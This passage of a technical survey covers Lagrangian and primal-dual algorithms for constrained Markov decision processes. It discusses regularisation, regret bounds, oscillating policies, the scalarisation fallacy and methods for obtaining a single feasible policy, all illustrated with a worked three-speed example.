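A smaller $\tau$ reduces the bias but makes the slope of $D_\tau$ change more abruptly. In a problem with one state, the derivative of the slope is the variance of the cost under $\pi_{\lambda,\tau}$ divided by $\tau$. For problems with many states, Gladin and colleagues bound the change in three steps. First, changing $\lambda$ changes the values $Q$ by a proportional amount. Second, a change of at most $x$ in these values changes the action probabilities in any state by at most $x/\tau$ in total. Third, the occupancy measure changes in proportion to the action probabilities.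 Their bound on the slope's rate of change is therefore of order $1/\tau$. The third step assumes that the effect of the starting state decays exponentially fast. Without this assumption, discounting still gives a bound of order $1/\tau$, with an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of their constant for the speed of this decay.

Because the slope cannot change abruptly, a nearly optimal multiplier now gives a nearly feasible policy. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of $\lambda$, Gladin and colleagues show that

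$$\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_{\lambda,\tau})-b\big)^2\;\le\;2M\big(D_\tau(\lambda)-\min D_\tau\big).$$

If the slope is steeply negative at $\lambda$, it must stay negative for some distance, so $D_\tau$ has room to fall. In the example with $\tau=1$, $M$ is at most 4. At $\lambda=1.2$, $D_\tau$ is 0.14 above its minimum, so the policy can overspend by at most about 1.05, and it actually overspends by 0.79. (The proof of their main theorem drops the square when it applies this bound, so the violation it states is too small when errors are small. Restoring the square root changes the number of steps by at most a constant factor.)

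Since $M$ is of order $1/\tau$, an error of $\varepsilon$ in minimising $D_\tau$ can cause a violation of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\tau}$, while the bias in the reward is of order $\tau$. Gladin and colleagues set $\tau=\varepsilon^{1/3}$, which makes both of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one millionth for both to be about 0.01.

Regularisation also limits the error in the slope caused by an approximate best response. In a problem with one state, a policy that falls short of the best regularised value by $\varepsilon$ gives a slope that is wrong by at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ at every multiplier, where $C$ is the largest absolute cost. Without the bonus no such bound exists, because at multipliers close enough to $4/3$ an arbitrarily small shortfall can replace fast with medium and change the slope from −2 to 1.

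## Algorithms that update the policy and the multipliers

To solve a CMDP by the Lagrangian method, an algorithm must find a multiplier that minimises the dual function and a corresponding policy. Dual descent trains a new best-response policy for every multiplier it tries. Primal-dual methods save computation by changing the policy only slightly before each multiplier update. With either approach, the last policy may far exceed the budget even when the average over all rounds is close to the constrained optimum.

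### Dual descent

Dual descent follows the slope of the dual function, the budget minus the cost of a best response, downhill. It starts with a multiplier $\lambda_0\ge0$ and a step size $\eta$, then repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy $\pi_t$ to optimality on the penalised reward $r-\lambda_t c$.
2. Measure its expected cost $J_c(\pi_t)$.
3. Raise the multiplier by $\eta$ for each unit of overspending, or lower it by $\eta$ for each unit of budget left over. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

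As a formula, the third step is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_t)-b)\big).$$

With several costs, the algorithm updates each multiplier using its own budget. In the example with three speeds and a budget of 2, a run from $\lambda_0=0$ with step size 0.5 goes as follows.

| Round | Multiplier | Best response | Cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fast | 4 | 1 |
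| 1 | 1 | fast | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | medium | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | medium | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | fast | 4 | 2 |

From round 1 on, the multiplier cycles through 1, 2 and 1.5. The agent goes fast once per cycle and medium twice, so its average cost over a cycle is 2 and its average reward is $22/3$. These averages match the constrained optimum, although no single policy in the run is optimal.

Starting at the optimal multiplier doesn't prevent the cycle. If the solver returns the fast policy at $\lambda=4/3$, the multiplier moves to $7/3$, then $11/6$, then back to $4/3$. A smaller step size narrows the range of multipliers, but the agent still switches between the fast and medium policies. With $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier ends up cycling through 1.3, 1.5 and 1.4.

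The average cost comes out right because the multiplier keeps a running total of the overspending. Each update adds at least $\eta\,(J_c(\pi_t)-b)$ to the multiplier, so after $T$ rounds

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-b\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

In the example, the multiplier never exceeds 2, so the average overspending is at most $4/T$. This inequality gives no information about the reward and is useful only if the multiplier stays bounded.

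### Regret and the averaged policy

A more general guarantee comes from treating the algorithm as repeated play of the Lagrangian game between the policy and the multiplier, with the multiplier kept between 0 and a cap $B$. A player's average regret is how much better it would have done per round by always making the single choice that is best in hindsight.

Let $d_t$ be the occupancy measure of $\pi_t$, and write $L(d,\lambda)=d\cdot r-\lambda(d\cdot c-b)$. The policy player has average regret at most $\varepsilon$ if

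$$\frac1T\sum_t L(d_t,\lambda_t)\;\ge\;\max_{d\in K}\frac1T\sum_t L(d,\lambda_t)-\varepsilon,$$

and the multiplier player has average regret at most $\delta$ if

$$\frac1T\sum_t L(d_t,\lambda_t)\;\le\;\min_{0\le\lambda\le B}\frac1T\sum_t L(d_t,\lambda)+\delta .$$

Let $\bar d$ and $\bar\lambda$ be the averages of $d_t$ and $\lambda_t$ over the run. For a fixed $d$ the Lagrangian is affine in $\lambda$, so the average of $L(d,\lambda_t)$ is $L(d,\bar\lambda)$. For a fixed $\lambda$ it is linear in $d$, so the average of $L(d_t,\lambda)$ is $L(\bar d,\lambda)$. Joining the two inequalities gives

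$$\max_{d\in K}L(d,\bar\lambda)\;\le\;\min_{0\le\lambda\le B}L(\bar d,\lambda)+\varepsilon+\delta .$$

The value $L(\bar d,\bar\lambda)$ lies between the minimum on the right and the maximum on the left. Neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon+\delta$ by deviating alone from $(\bar d,\bar\lambda)$, so this pair is an $(\varepsilon+\delta)$-approximate saddle point. Zahavy and colleagues state the theorem for any convex objective and credit it to Abernethy and Wang.

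The average $\bar d$ is the occupancy measure of the mixture policy, which draws one of $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_{T-1}$ at random at the start and follows it throughout. The theorem does not cover a policy made by averaging action probabilities or network weights.

We still have to bound the two regrets. In dual descent, the policy player sees $\lambda_t$ before choosing and responds optimally, so its regret is at most zero. If each response is only within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the player's regret is at most $\varepsilon$.

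For the multiplier player, write $g_t=b-J_c(\pi_t)$ for the slope, and suppose that $|g_t|\le G$. Moving a number to the nearest point of $[0,B]$ never takes it further from any $\lambda$ in that interval, so

$$(\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda)^2\;\le\;(\lambda_t-\eta g_t-\lambda)^2=(\lambda_t-\lambda)^2-2\eta\,g_t(\lambda_t-\lambda)+\eta^2g_t^2 .$$

The product $g_t(\lambda_t-\lambda)$ equals $L(d_t,\lambda_t)-L(d_t,\lambda)$, which is the multiplier player's regret against $\lambda$ in round $t$. When we add up the rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and last. Starting from $\lambda_0=0$, this gives

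$$\delta\;\le\;\frac{B^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

Setting $\eta=B/(G\sqrt T)$ makes the bound $BG/\sqrt T$. With $B=4$ and $G=2$, lowering the bound to 0.01 takes 640,000 rounds, and each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

The guarantee can be loose. Over one cycle in the example, the Lagrangian averages $(8+8+7.5)/3\approx7.83$. Because the average cost equals the budget, any fixed multiplier would have given $22/3$. The multiplier player's regret is therefore 0.5. The average multiplier is 1.5, against which the best fixed policy would have scored 7.5, so the policy player's regret is $-1/3$. It is negative because the player's policy changes with the multiplier. The regrets sum to $1/6$, and all of this error is in the multiplier, since $D(1.5)$ is $1/6$ above the minimum of $D$.

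### From regret to a bound on the violation

The policy player could in principle make up for overspending with extra reward. Let $v=\max(0,\,\bar d\cdot c-b)$ be the violation of the mixture policy. The multiplier that hurts this policy most is $B$ if it overspends and 0 otherwise, so the smallest value of $L(\bar d,\lambda)$ is $\bar d\cdot r-Bv$. By weak duality, the largest value of $L(d,\bar\lambda)$ is at least the best constrained reward $J^*(b)$. The theorem then gives

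$$J^*(b)-\bar d\cdot r+Bv\;\le\;\varepsilon+\delta .$$

Since $Bv$ is not negative, the reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. To bound $v$, we need to know how much extra reward overspending can earn. The optimal multiplier is the shadow price of the budget, so $\bar d\cdot r\le J^*(b)+\lambda^*v$. Substituting this gives $(B-\lambda^*)\,v\le\varepsilon+\delta$, and therefore, for any cap $B>\lambda^*$,

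$$v\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{B-\lambda^*}.$$

If the cap equals $\lambda^*$, the combined inequality no longer bounds the overspending. In the example with $B=4/3$, always going fast earns $8/3$ more than the constrained optimum and incurs a penalty of $8/3$ for overspending, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero even though the agent uses twice its budget. A cap of 1 is worse, because the multiplier rises to 1 and stays there while the agent goes fast in every round.

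The cap must therefore be above $\lambda^*$, which is unknown in advance. The Slater condition gives an upper bound on $\lambda^*$, and a cap of twice that bound is high enough.

### Natural policy gradient primal-dual

Primal-dual methods avoid solving a reinforcement learning problem for every multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* presents them as dual descent with the inner training reduced to one step. This can work because a small change in the multiplier barely changes the penalised reward, so the previous policy is a good starting point for the next round. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method in deep reinforcement learning, also alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier.

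Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyse a version called NPG-PD. It starts with a policy that chooses all actions equally often and a multiplier of 0, then repeats three steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy $\pi_t$ on the penalised reward $r-\lambda_tc$ to find the advantage $A_t(s,a)$ of each action. This is the extra return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi_t$, compared with following $\pi_t$ from the start.
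2. Raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower that of the others.
3. Move the multiplier by a step size times the overspending of $\pi_t$, and keep it between 0 and the cap $B$.

The policy update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}A_t(s,a)\Big),$$

and the multiplier update is the one from dual descent, with step size $\eta_2$ and the added cap.

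The policy has one parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ per state-action pair and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$. An ordinary gradient step barely changes the policy in states the agent seldom visits. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour. With this parametrisation the visit frequencies cancel, which gives the update above.

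In the example, suppose $\eta_2=0.5$ and the update multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of 0.1 times its advantage. The initial policy has an expected cost of $5/3$, so the multiplier stays at 0. After one update, the agent goes fast 49% of the time, medium 33% and slow 18%, and the expected cost is about 2.29. The multiplier then rises to about 0.15. Dual descent would have switched immediately to a policy that always goes fast.

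For the main theorem, Ding and colleagues assume that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, that the algorithm can evaluate every policy exactly, and that some policy has slack $\xi>0$. They measure returns, costs and slack as plain discounted sums. The optimal multiplier is then at most $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, and they set the cap to twice that. With $\eta_1=2\log|A|$ and $\eta_2=2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$, the averages over $T$ rounds satisfy

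$$\text{reward shortfall}\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad \text{violation}\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. For a version with ordinary gradients, Ding and colleagues prove only a rate of $1/T^{1/4}$, with a factor of $|S||A|$, and they assume the initial policy earns at least the optimal constrained reward. The constants in the better result are still large. With $\gamma=0.99$, returns can be as high as 100, and guaranteeing a reward shortfall of at most 1 takes 4.9 billion rounds.

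The proof follows the regret argument, but a single policy step is not a best response, so the policy's regret needs a separate bound. This bound only has to compare the policies $\pi_t$ with the constrained optimum $\pi^*$. The proof tracks the relative entropy between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_t$, which measures how far apart their action probabilities are. The relative entropy is at most $\log|A|$ at the start, and rounds in which $\pi_t$ does much worse than $\pi^*$ tend to reduce it, so there cannot be too many such rounds.

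Updating the multiplier adds an error proportional to $\eta_2$, because each change in $\lambda_t$ changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. Each policy step improves the return for the current penalised reward, but it may lower the unpenalised reward or raise the cost. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to averages over the run, not to any particular policy.

The policies can keep oscillating. Suppose the agent in the example can only go fast or medium, and goes fast with probability $p$. The log-odds of going fast then change at a rate proportional to $4-3\lambda$, and the multiplier changes at a rate proportional to $3p-1$. Both rates are zero at the saddle point, where $p=1/3$ and $\lambda=4/3$. But each rate depends only on the other variable, so $p$ keeps growing after passing $1/3$ as long as $\lambda$ is below $4/3$.

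With very small steps, $p$ and $\lambda$ move around the saddle point in a closed loop. With larger fixed steps, the loops widen until $\lambda$ reaches one of its limits. Over a closed loop, $\lambda$ returns to its starting value, so $3p-1$ averages zero and $p$ averages $1/3$. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* reports oscillations of this kind when NPG-PD runs on a problem with one state and two actions.

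Deploying the mixture policy requires storing every policy from the run. Its guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, so the policy drawn may violate the constraints. Adding regularisation can stop the oscillation and yield a single usable policy.

### Two timescales

Making one variable change much more slowly than the other may stop the oscillation. Two-timescale methods use step sizes $a_k$ for the slow variable and $b_k$ for the fast one. Both shrink to zero, and so does the ratio $a_k/b_k$. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that the variables can move any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that random errors die out. The slow variable then changes as if the fast one had already settled at its best response.

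Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, tests this on the problem of minimising $x$ subject to $x\ge1/2$, where $x$ is the probability of choosing one of two actions. The Lagrangian is

$$x+\lambda\big(\tfrac12-x\big).$$

Here $x$ makes the Lagrangian small and $\lambda$ makes it large. The best response is $x=0$ for $\lambda<1$ and $x=1$ for $\lambda>1$, so the optimal multiplier is 1. He uses step sizes of $1/k$ for one variable and $1/\sqrt k$ for the other, then swaps them. (The squares of $1/\sqrt k$ have an infinite sum, but this does no harm because the simulation has no noise.)

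Only the slow variable converges to its optimal value. When $x$ is slow, it approaches $1/2$. When $\lambda$ is slow, it approaches 1, but $x$ keeps moving between 0 and 1. A slow multiplier minimises the dual function, but the policy follows the best response, which jumps when the multiplier passes its optimal value.

Nevertheless, almost all the two-timescale papers on CMDPs that Szepesvári surveys update the multiplier more slowly than the policy, including Borkar's 2005 actor-critic algorithm and later work by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor. He suggests that they do so because the analysis is simpler and because any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the fast part. His conclusion that the approach cannot work is right when every optimal policy randomises, as in his example, but too strong in general. With a budget of 5 in the example with three speeds, $\lambda^*$ is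 0 and going fast is the only best response, so the policy settles on going fast even with a slow multiplier.

When the multiplier is updated slowly, the average of $x$ weighted by the step sizes also converges to $1/2$, but slowly. Each update adds $a_k(\tfrac12-x_k)$ to $\lambda$, so this average differs from $1/2$ by the total change in $\lambda$ divided by the sum of the $a_k$. After a million updates with $a_k=1/k$, the sum is only about 14, so if $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1, the average is still about 0.07 too low. NPG-PD avoids this slow convergence by using constant step sizes, although its step size for the multiplier is also smaller than the one for the policy when $T$ is large.

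When the policy is the slow variable, the usual convergence arguments do not apply, because the best multiplier for a policy that overspends is infinite. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of this version and listed it as an open problem in 2020. In his simulation, it oscillated and converged slowly even on a very simple problem. It also needs a learner that improves its policy in small steps, because a solver that returns a new best response each time would make the policy jump.

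### Learning from samples

The guarantees so far assume that returns and costs are known exactly. In practice, an algorithm estimates them from a limited number of runs, and the estimation errors affect the policy and multiplier updates differently.

The multiplier player can use noisy cost estimates as long as they are unbiased. For any comparison multiplier fixed in advance, the regret bound then holds in expectation, with $G^2$ replaced by the mean square of the estimated slope. Errors in separate rounds partly cancel, so no single estimate needs to be accurate. Errors in training the policy do not cancel this way, because a policy that falls short of the best response in every round adds its full average shortfall to the regret.

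Zahavy and colleagues work out how many samples accurate responses require for long-run average rewards. In round $k$, they train the policy to within $1/\sqrt k$ of the best response. Getting within $\varepsilon_k$ of it takes about $1/\varepsilon_k^2$ samples, so round $k$ needs about $k$ samples and $T$ rounds need about $T^2/2$. A final error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and therefore about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, ignoring logarithmic and other factors.

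Ding and colleagues prove that the sample-based version of NPG-PD also needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ simulated runs per round, for a total on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ runs. Their earlier analysis required $1/\varepsilon^6$. If the policy has fewer parameters than there are state-action pairs, an additional error may remain however many samples the algorithm uses. Its size depends on how well the policy's features can represent the values of actions in the states that an optimal policy visits.

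A simulator that can start from any state-action pair makes the problem easier. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, use such a simulator to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Their algorithm updates the occupancy measure directly and treats the value function as a set of multipliers for the flow equations. Each update needs only one state-action pair and one next state, so the algorithm doesn't evaluate policies separately. Its sample count can't be compared directly with that of NPG-PD, because a sample here is a single transition, while Ding and colleagues count whole runs.

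To keep the estimates unbiased, the algorithm divides each observation by the probability of drawing that state-action pair. Rare pairs therefore produce very large gradient estimates. The mean square of these estimates has no upper limit, so the regret bound with $G^2$ does not apply. Bai and colleagues use relative entropy instead of squared distance to control the resulting errors.

Both groups can also remove the remaining violation by training with a slightly smaller budget. If the algorithm's error is at most $\kappa$, a budget of $b-\kappa$ keeps the average cost within $b$. This lowers the reward by about $\lambda^*\kappa$, so in the example with three speeds, training with a budget of 1.9 instead of 2 lowers the reward by about 0.13. In NPG-PD this guarantee covers only the average over rounds, and individual policies may exceed the original budget.

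## Obtaining a single policy that meets the constraints

The smallest value of the dual function equals the best constrained reward, but several policies can maximise the penalised reward at the minimising multiplier $\lambda^*$, including some that exceed the budget. The average over a training run approaches the optimum, but an engineer usually deploys one policy and needs it to meet the constraints by itself.

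### The scalarisation fallacy

In the example with three speeds and a budget of 2, the optimal multiplier is $4/3$. With this multiplier, an agent that goes fast with probability $p$ and at medium speed otherwise earns the same penalised reward for every $p$.

| Probability of fast | Reward | Cost | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 14/3 |
| 1/3 | 22/3 | 2 | 14/3 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 5/2 | 14/3 |
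| 1 | 10 | 4 | 14/3 |

Only $p=1/3$ solves the constrained problem, and every larger $p$ exceeds the budget. Every row has the same penalised reward, so an algorithm that uses only that reward cannot distinguish between them.

Finding $\lambda^*$ and then solving a single ordinary problem with the reward $r-\lambda^*c$ may not give a solution to the CMDP. The constrained optimum does maximise this reward, but other policies may maximise it too. At least one maximiser is always deterministic, while some CMDPs have no deterministic solution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the name "scalarisation fallacy" for the idea that this method always works.

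*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the optimal multipliers carry no information about the policy. An agent moves between a base and two regions that it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base, but must spend at least a third of its time in each region. One optimal policy is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability, which puts the agent in each of the three places a third of the time.

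Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the penalties for a step outside the first and second region, respectively. Up to a constant, the penalised reward is 1 at the base, $\lambda_1$ in the first region and $\lambda_2$ in the second. If both penalties are below 1, the agent should return to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If the larger penalty is above 1, the agent should stay in the corresponding region forever. At the optimal penalties, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, all three places give the same penalised reward, so every policy is a best response. Finding an optimal policy among the best responses is then as hard as the original problem.

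The difficulty does not arise when the best response is unique. In the example with three speeds and a budget of 1, always going medium is optimal, and any multiplier strictly between $4/3$ and 6 makes it the only best response. A fixed penalty then works, although the designer still has to find one in that range.

Zahavy and colleagues show that no single reward can replace certain convex objectives. This has limited consequences for the claim that one reward can express any goal, because the result compares whole sets of solutions. In their example, an agent should spread its time as evenly as possible, as measured by entropy. A reward of zero everywhere makes the right policy optimal, but it also makes every other policy optimal.

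Both negative results keep the states and actions as they are and fix the reward in advance, so they do not apply to a reward that changes during training or depends on extra information, such as how much of a constraint's limit has already been used. Zahavy and colleagues show that a changing reward is enough for any convex objective, but their guarantee is for the average of the policies. Szepesvári concludes that better algorithms for single-reward problems may also help with constrained ones, because an outer loop can improve the policy for the current Lagrange multipliers while a faster inner loop adjusts them.

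### Mixture policies and violations that cancel

An agent can follow the average over a run by using the mixture policy, but storing the policy from every round can be prohibitive. With $\gamma=0.99$, NPG-PD is guaranteed a reward shortfall of at most 1 after 4.9 billion rounds, which would mean storing 4.9 billion policies.

In a small finite problem, one can average the occupancy measures and compute a single stationary policy from the average. With neural networks, the occupancy measures are not available, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe finding one set of parameters for the average policy as a difficult problem in itself.

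The constraint also holds only on average over the random draw, which *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* describes as undesirable for safety-critical uses. If a company drew a policy for each of its robots from the cycling run of dual descent, about a third of the robots would run at twice the budget.

Similar cancellation can hide violations during training. Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways to add up the overspending over $K$ episodes:

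$$\text{weak regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-b\big),\qquad \text{strong regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-b\big).$$

Each cycle in the cycling run has one round of fast, which exceeds the limit by 2, and two rounds of medium, each of which stays 1 below it. The weak regret of a cycle is therefore 0, but its strong regret is 2, so strong regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm can have an excellent bound on weak regret and still violate the constraint in a third of all episodes.

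A bound on strong regret limits how often violations occur. If the strong regret after $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt K$, then at most $\sqrt K/\varepsilon$ episodes can violate the constraint by $\varepsilon$ or more. For a million episodes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1%. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta asked in 2020 whether any Lagrangian method could achieve strong regret that grows more slowly than $K$. Methods based on linear programming could already do so, but they require a lot of computation when there are many states and actions.

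### A price that rises with spending

Müller and colleagues answer the question for one class of problems with the augmented Lagrangian method. Instead of a fixed price per unit of cost, each round uses a quadratic penalty. With rewards in place of their objective costs, the policy maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-b)\big)^2,$$

and the multiplier then moves as in dual descent. The price of one more unit of cost is now $\lambda+\eta(J_c(\pi)-b)$ whenever this is positive, so it rises as the policy spends more. This breaks the tie. At $\lambda=4/3$, going fast more than a third of the time pushes the price above $4/3$, where medium is better, and going fast less often pushes it below $4/3$, where fast is better.

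In the example with $\eta=0.5$ and a starting multiplier of 0, the first policy always goes fast and the multiplier rises to 1. The second policy goes fast five ninths of the time, which raises the multiplier to $4/3$. The third goes fast exactly a third of the time, and the policy and multiplier stay the same after that.

The quadratic term that provides this stability also makes the problem in each round harder, because it is not linear in the occupancy measure and so no single penalised reward represents it. Müller and colleagues use a Frank–Wolfe scheme, which solves a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. Each step sets the penalty weight from the current constraint value, finds a best response to the resulting reward, and mixes it into the solution so far.

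Their agent learns in an unknown environment with few states and a fixed number of steps per episode. It assumes low costs for actions it has rarely tried, which encourages it to explore them. With high probability, the strong regrets for reward and cost both grow roughly as $\sqrt K$. The analysis requires the estimated problem to remain strictly feasible, so the agent must start with a known strictly feasible policy. It first repeats that policy for a number of episodes that can grow as the inverse square of the policy's slack. Müller and colleagues therefore describe the open question as only partly settled.

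### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep and use the oscillation. They train one policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ that takes the multipliers as an extra input, sampling values of $\lambda$ and using the penalised reward for each. The multipliers stay fixed within each training run, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy, which learns the best response to every multiplier.

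The multiplier changes only during deployment. The agent divides its run into epochs of $T_0$ steps. After each epoch, it measures the average cost per step and updates the multiplier as in dual descent, with step size $\eta$.

In the example with three speeds, the agent follows the cycle of dual descent as a schedule. After the first epoch, it repeats a pattern of one epoch at fast speed and two at medium. This schedule is a single policy that requires no random draw, and its average cost over a single run approaches 2.

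The multiplier keeps a running total of how far the policy has exceeded the constraint's budget, which serves as a memory. When this total builds up, the larger penalty makes the policy switch to an action that uses less of the budget. A CMDP always has an optimal policy without memory, but this simple memory makes it unnecessary to search for one.

The guarantee applies to long-run average rewards. Suppose some policy is strictly feasible, the cost in each step differs from the budget by at most $B$, and the average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. Then, with probability one, the average cost of a run is within the budget in the limit, and the expected average reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum. With $\eta=0.5$ and $B=2$, this bound is 1, but the cycle in the example loses no reward.

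This approach has several drawbacks. The agent must keep measuring its costs and updating the multiplier for as long as it operates. Training has to cover a range of multipliers, and the guarantee no longer holds if the policy has learned poor responses to some of them. The budget also applies only in the long run. In the example, some epochs have a cost of 4, and the average over the first 100 epochs exceeds the budget by 0.02. A task that lasts a few minutes may end before the violations have averaged out.

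In the monitoring problem with three regions, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran 1,000 epochs of ten steps. The policy switched between always staying in the first region and always leaving it, and on average spent a third of its time there, as required. A primal-dual method, which has to relearn its policy whenever the multiplier changes, switched in the same way over 400,000 epochs. One of its switches came about 8,000 epochs after the multiplier had passed 1, so its temporary violations were larger.

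They also tested a continuous version in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four constraints. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test shows that it can meet the constraints, but not how much reward it gives up to do so.

### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

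Entropy regularisation makes the best response to each multiplier unique. Solving the penalised problem at the regularised problem's optimal multiplier therefore gives the constrained optimum of the regularised problem, which is the step that fails in the scalarisation fallacy without regularisation. In the example with entropy weight $\tau=1$, dual descent with the same step size of 0.5 converges almost immediately.

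| Round | Multiplier | Fast | Medium | Slow | Cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | below 0.001 | 3.95 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.745 | 0.253 | 0.002 | 3.23 | 1.590 |
| 2 | 1.590 | 0.314 | 0.678 | 0.008 | 1.93 | 1.557 |
| 3 | 1.557 | 0.336 | 0.656 | 0.008 | 2.00 | 1.557 |

The fast convergence is partly luck. Near the minimum, each update multiplies the remaining error in $\lambda$ by about $1-\eta v/\tau$, where $v$ is the variance of the cost under the current policy, here about 2. This factor is close to zero with $\eta=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, but lowering $\tau$ to 0.25 would make it about −3, so the errors would grow and the multiplier would keep oscillating. Lowering $\tau$ to reduce the bias from the entropy bonus therefore requires smaller steps and more rounds.

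A second regularisation term, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$, is often added to the dual function. The multiplier update becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\mu)\lambda_t+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_t)-b)\big).$$

The factor $1-\eta\mu$ makes the effect of old errors fade, which matters when the policy is only an approximate best response. However, the final policy exceeds the limit $b$, because when a positive multiplier stops changing, the cost equals $b+\mu\lambda$.

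Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), use both terms with the same weight $\tau$ and update the policy and the multiplier at the same time with equal step sizes. The effect is easiest to see if the agent can only go fast or medium. Let $p$ be the probability of going fast and $x$ its log-odds. With very small steps,

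$$\frac{dx}{dt}=4-3\lambda-\tau x,\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=3p-1-\tau\lambda .$$

Without the terms in $\tau$, these are the equations that made the unregularised method circle the saddle point. The new terms act like friction and turn the loops into an inward spiral. With $\tau=0.1$, each loop near the centre is about a third smaller than the one before. The step size must stay below about 0.09, because finite steps push the loops outwards and would otherwise overcome the friction. (Some deep reinforcement learning methods damp the multiplier with PID control instead.)

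The spiral ends at a policy that goes fast about 38% of the time and exceeds the budget of 2 by 0.135. Ding and colleagues remove such violations by training with a slightly smaller budget. Here a budget of 1.864 would bring the final policy's cost to exactly 2, so that policy would meet the constraint. In NPG-PD, a smaller budget keeps only the average over rounds within the limit.

### Optimistic gradient steps

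Regularisation introduces a bias because it moves the saddle point. Optimistic gradient methods avoid this by changing only the steps. In a common form, a variable moves along $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $g_{t-1}$ the previous one. This is what the next gradient would be if it changed again by as much as it just did, so the variable begins to turn before it overshoots.

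Suppose again that the agent can only go fast or medium, and that $p$ and $\lambda$ take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1. The slope for $p$ is $4-3\lambda$ and the slope for $\lambda$ is $3p-1$. Away from the limits on $p$ and $\lambda$, each step increases the distance from the saddle point by about 4.4%. Optimistic steps of the same size reduce the distance by about 5.1% per step in the long run and converge to the exact saddle point, $p=1/3$ and $\lambda=4/3$.

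Ding and colleagues prove that an optimistic policy-gradient method converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The number of steps needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ therefore grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. However, the constant depends on the problem, and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* notes that it may be arbitrarily bad.

The evidence for deep reinforcement learning is mainly experimental. Müller and colleagues report that Moskovitz and co-authors added optimistic gradients to well-known Lagrangian algorithms with good results. The accompanying theory covers only an idealised algorithm that requires full knowledge of the CMDP and uses implicit updates, in which each step depends on the point it reaches.

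### How many updates the final policy needs

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from October 2026, gives the strongest general bounds among the methods it compares. It uses entropy regularisation and the quadratic term on the multiplier, and studies how accurately the algorithm must solve the problem for each multiplier. The policy update is a regularised natural policy gradient step. With the step size used for the single-loop results, it simplifies to

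$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $Q$ is the regularised action value of the current policy for the current penalised reward. In the example with three speeds, one such update gives the exact regularised best response, because the agent's choice does not affect its future. With many states, the values themselves depend on the policy, and reaching the best response takes several updates.

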